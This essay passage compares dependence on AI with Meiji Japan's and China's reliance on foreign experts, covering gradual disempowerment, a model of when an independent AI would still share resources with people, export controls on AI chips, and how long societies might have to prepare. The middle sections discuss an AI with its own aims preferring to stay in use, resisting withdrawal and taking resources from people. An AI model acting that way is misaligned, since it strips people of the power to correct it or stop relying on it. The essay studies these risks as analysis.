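The Meiji government taxed farmers and conscripted their sons, so it had its own reasons to keep them healthy and teach them to read. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. If AI took over that work, people would lose some of their influence, even if nobody planned it and no AI disobeyed an order. They call this gradual disempowerment.

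A government that got most of its revenue from firms run by AI, for example, would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens. It could also use AI to shape their beliefs, making it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its developers intended would not be enough to stop this process, and they know of no concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

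If they are right, people could lose the power to stop relying on AI before most of them wanted to stop. Voters would have to persuade the government to give up its main source of income when it needed them least. As a mild precedent, the Nationalist government was cautious about changing a customs service that brought in about half its revenue.

Several replies accept part of this argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that power could become concentrated in a few hands but doubts that those few people would lose power too. It argues that only some dozens of people would control the leading countries and AI companies. If their AI systems did what they wanted, truthful superintelligent assistants could warn them that they were heading for catastrophe, and they would have little reason to carry on.

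That is a good reply to the claim that every human would lose power, but it is little comfort to anyone outside the small group. Leaders also ignore sound warnings when they want something else badly enough, as Tokuno Ryosuke did when he rejected Alexander Shand's advice on banknotes. A leader who knew that stopping without a rival meant falling behind that rival might do the same.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues instead that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute AI's earnings to those who had lost their jobs. This assumes that governments would keep responding to voters whose taxes and labour they no longer needed, which is the point in dispute. Japan's history gives the argument some support, because opponents of the foreign judges helped to stop the treaty three years before Japan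 had a parliament. But the Japanese government still needed their taxes and labour.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem of advanced AI and finds no good solution among those proposed. A comment under it replies that the solution is corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility would preserve the power to stop relying on AI, but somebody would still have to give the order and accept the losses from stopping.

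*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios more generally for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. A pause of several years might give people time to notice what was happening and respond. Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that governments would have weaker reasons to serve people they did not need. It is much less certain that those reasons would disappear, or that people would do nothing while they still had some influence.

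### Whether the AI would leave

Foreign employees in Japan had homes to go back to and contracts that ran out, and the Soviet experts in China obeyed a recall. An AI has no home country and no career that depends on obeying a recall. In some ways this makes it easier to dismiss, because its owner can switch it off without paying for a journey home, and it will not necessarily mind. It might even help people manage without it, as Siebold and Williams helped Japan reduce its dependence on foreigners.

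An AI with aims of its own might behave as if it preferred to stay in use. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites earlier arguments that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, and studies in which AI systems behaved as if they had goals their developers did not intend. Some prominent researchers expect less trouble. Yann LeCun thinks AI will remain subservient however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. Stuart Russell argues that a machine built to satisfy human preferences, but uncertain what they are, would defer to human control.

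Mohseni works out what would happen if an AI did not care about people at all. In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI produces κ(1 − x), where κ is its output per unit, as long as x is enough to sustain the human labour and institutions it uses. If it took everything and did without people, it would produce κθ, where θ measures its independence from them on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore gains from dealing with people only if

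κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ

People's position depends on how well the AI could manage without them, and not directly on how capable the AI is, because κ cancels out.

If people hold a share x of all resources, their benefit is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of the resources they hold. Before AI, s was 1 and people held all the resources, so x was also 1. To be as well off afterwards, they need sx to equal 1, which means a share of 1/s. If AI made their resources four times as productive, they would need a quarter of the total.

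| Independence of the AI (θ) | Largest share it would give up | People compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Just under a half | Can be better off |
| 0.9 | Just under a tenth | Worse off |
| 1 | Nothing | Worse off |

The table assumes that people need less than a tenth of the resources to go on working and that they cannot harm the AI. If they could harm it, the AI would have a further reason to make a deal. But in this example, a fully independent AI would make a deal only if people could destroy more than a quarter of everything it could produce.

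Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will become independent of people. New tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI would still need people. Barnett, whom the paper cites for the opposing view, argues that an AI that didn't need people would also have less reason to harm them. That is reasonable, but people could still lose land or energy to a more productive AI, even if it didn't aim to harm them.

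An agreement on when the AI should give up its role would not help much either. Theorists of conflict point out that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Japan's contracts worked because a ministry could stop paying a foreign expert, who could do little about it. If people doubted that a future AI would give up its role when asked, they would do better to reduce their reliance while they could still enforce that decision.

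The ability to stop using an AI could be valuable even to people who intend to keep using it. Mohseni also considers what happens when many versions of an AI compete and those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Well-behaved versions then last only if the others are reliably penalized, for instance because developers retire them or customers leave. Customers who could not do without AI could still switch to a different one, but switching would not help if all the available versions behaved badly.

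The AI might also be purely a tool, with no aims of its own. In that case, as Mohseni notes, the people on the other side of the bargain are those who control it. The company that owned it would have the usual commercial reasons to keep its customers, and it could lobby, cut prices or make its product hard to replace. It would also have shareholders to answer to, unlike Gustave Boissonade, who argued against foreign judges while Japan was paying him.

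### A country cut off from another country's AI

The closest AI parallel to the Soviet withdrawal of 1960 is a government cutting another country off from its AI, or from the machines needed to build AI. The United States took a step in this direction with a new rule in November 2026. It already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries that had the chips. The rule is meant to close this route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

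According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs an American licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies worldwide, and linked data centres count as one. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

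Ninety days is longer than China had in 1960, and Chinese companies also had a much earlier warning, because the United States has been tightening its chip controls since October 2022. They have used the time to train researchers and develop competitive models of their own, so their position is more like that of China's nuclear programme than that of the Tangshan steelworks.

The reported effects so far are delays. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, which the new rule could delay until early 2027 or later. These accounts come from unnamed people, and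 Moonshot had not yet lost all its overseas computing power.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* notes that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are adding to the pressure by making it harder to use distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation is like learning from a foreign expert by asking questions, and the companies' restrictions are rather like the Soviet commander's order that General Savelyev stop answering them. According to The Business Times, these restrictions contributed to Z.AI's delay.

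Z.AI has also tried to make better use of limited resources. In late November it released a model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company says a new design lets this model match others three or four times as large. If so, the shortage has pushed the company to make a useful improvement, but it could do so only because its engineers already understood the old design.

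Downloadable models are a partial safeguard for countries that fear a similar cut-off. Once a company publishes a model, anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy, and no government can recall it. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Chinese models of this kind are spreading abroad, which has worried officials in Washington and started a debate about banning them. A country cut off from American AI could therefore fall back on a Chinese model, and one cut off from Chinese AI could use an American model if a company published a good enough one.

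The fallback might be noticeably worse. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 98 per cent of the problems with web access, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a downloadable model, solved 54 per cent with the same access. The best downloadable model may come closer to GPT-6 Astra.

A downloaded model also doesn't improve unless somebody works on it, and the chips that run it eventually wear out. A country with a copy but no researchers would have operating independence without design independence, like the steel plants that received Soviet furnaces but no training. Unlike those plants, the country could learn a good deal about using and adapting its copy from the model itself.

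### When everyone relies on AI

None of these safeguards would help humanity as a whole stop relying on superintelligent AI, because a downloaded model or a competitor's model is still an AI. People could protect themselves against a single company by switching between several, as Japanese railways switched from British to American locomotives, but they still wouldn't be doing the work themselves.

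After 1960 China could still learn from other countries, but people who gave up superintelligent AI would have no equally skilled experts to turn to. They could rely only on one another, whatever the AI had taught them, and the simpler tools they had kept.

Nobody would force people to give up superintelligent AI, either. Moscow ended China's reliance on Soviet experts, and extraterritoriality gave Japanese ministers a continuing reason to want to manage without foreigners. If the AI worked well, cost little and never humiliated anyone, people would be most like the Chinese leaders who twice asked the Soviet experts to stay. Those leaders had good reason to ask, since they still had factories to build and the experts were useful.

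A serious accident could persuade people to stop relying on superintelligent AI. But they might also need the AI's help to deal with the damage, which would make it a bad time to start training replacements.

### How long people might have to prepare

All this might happen much more slowly than AI improves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep getting better quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how fast AI improves. For example, even if an AI designed good drugs in a week, clinical trials would take years unless regulators found safe ways to shorten them.

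They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Their article announces a new research organisation and mostly sets out its founders' views, so it is not strong evidence. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, makes a fuller case. It argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, AI's spread lags decades behind its invention.

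If they are right, hospitals and electricity grid operators might have as long to prepare as Meiji Japan had, with many experienced staff still at work to teach the next generation. Fields whose work is easy to check would have less time. A physics department can start using AI for its calculations as soon as the answers are reliable, without a regulator's permission.

However, a slow transition has the drawback that people who know the old methods retire in the meantime. If careers last 40 years and a profession has equal numbers of every age, a quarter of its members retire within ten years and half within 20. A hospital that had relied on AI for only two years could probably go back to its old methods, but after 20 years it could do so only if it had kept training new doctors in them.

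Kapoor and colleagues think that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving old arrangements for their own sake. Their example is people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

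Having some human experts keep practicing their skills would fit that aim while still allowing AI in hospitals and on the roads. This would have to start while the AI was working well, when the expense would be hardest to justify.
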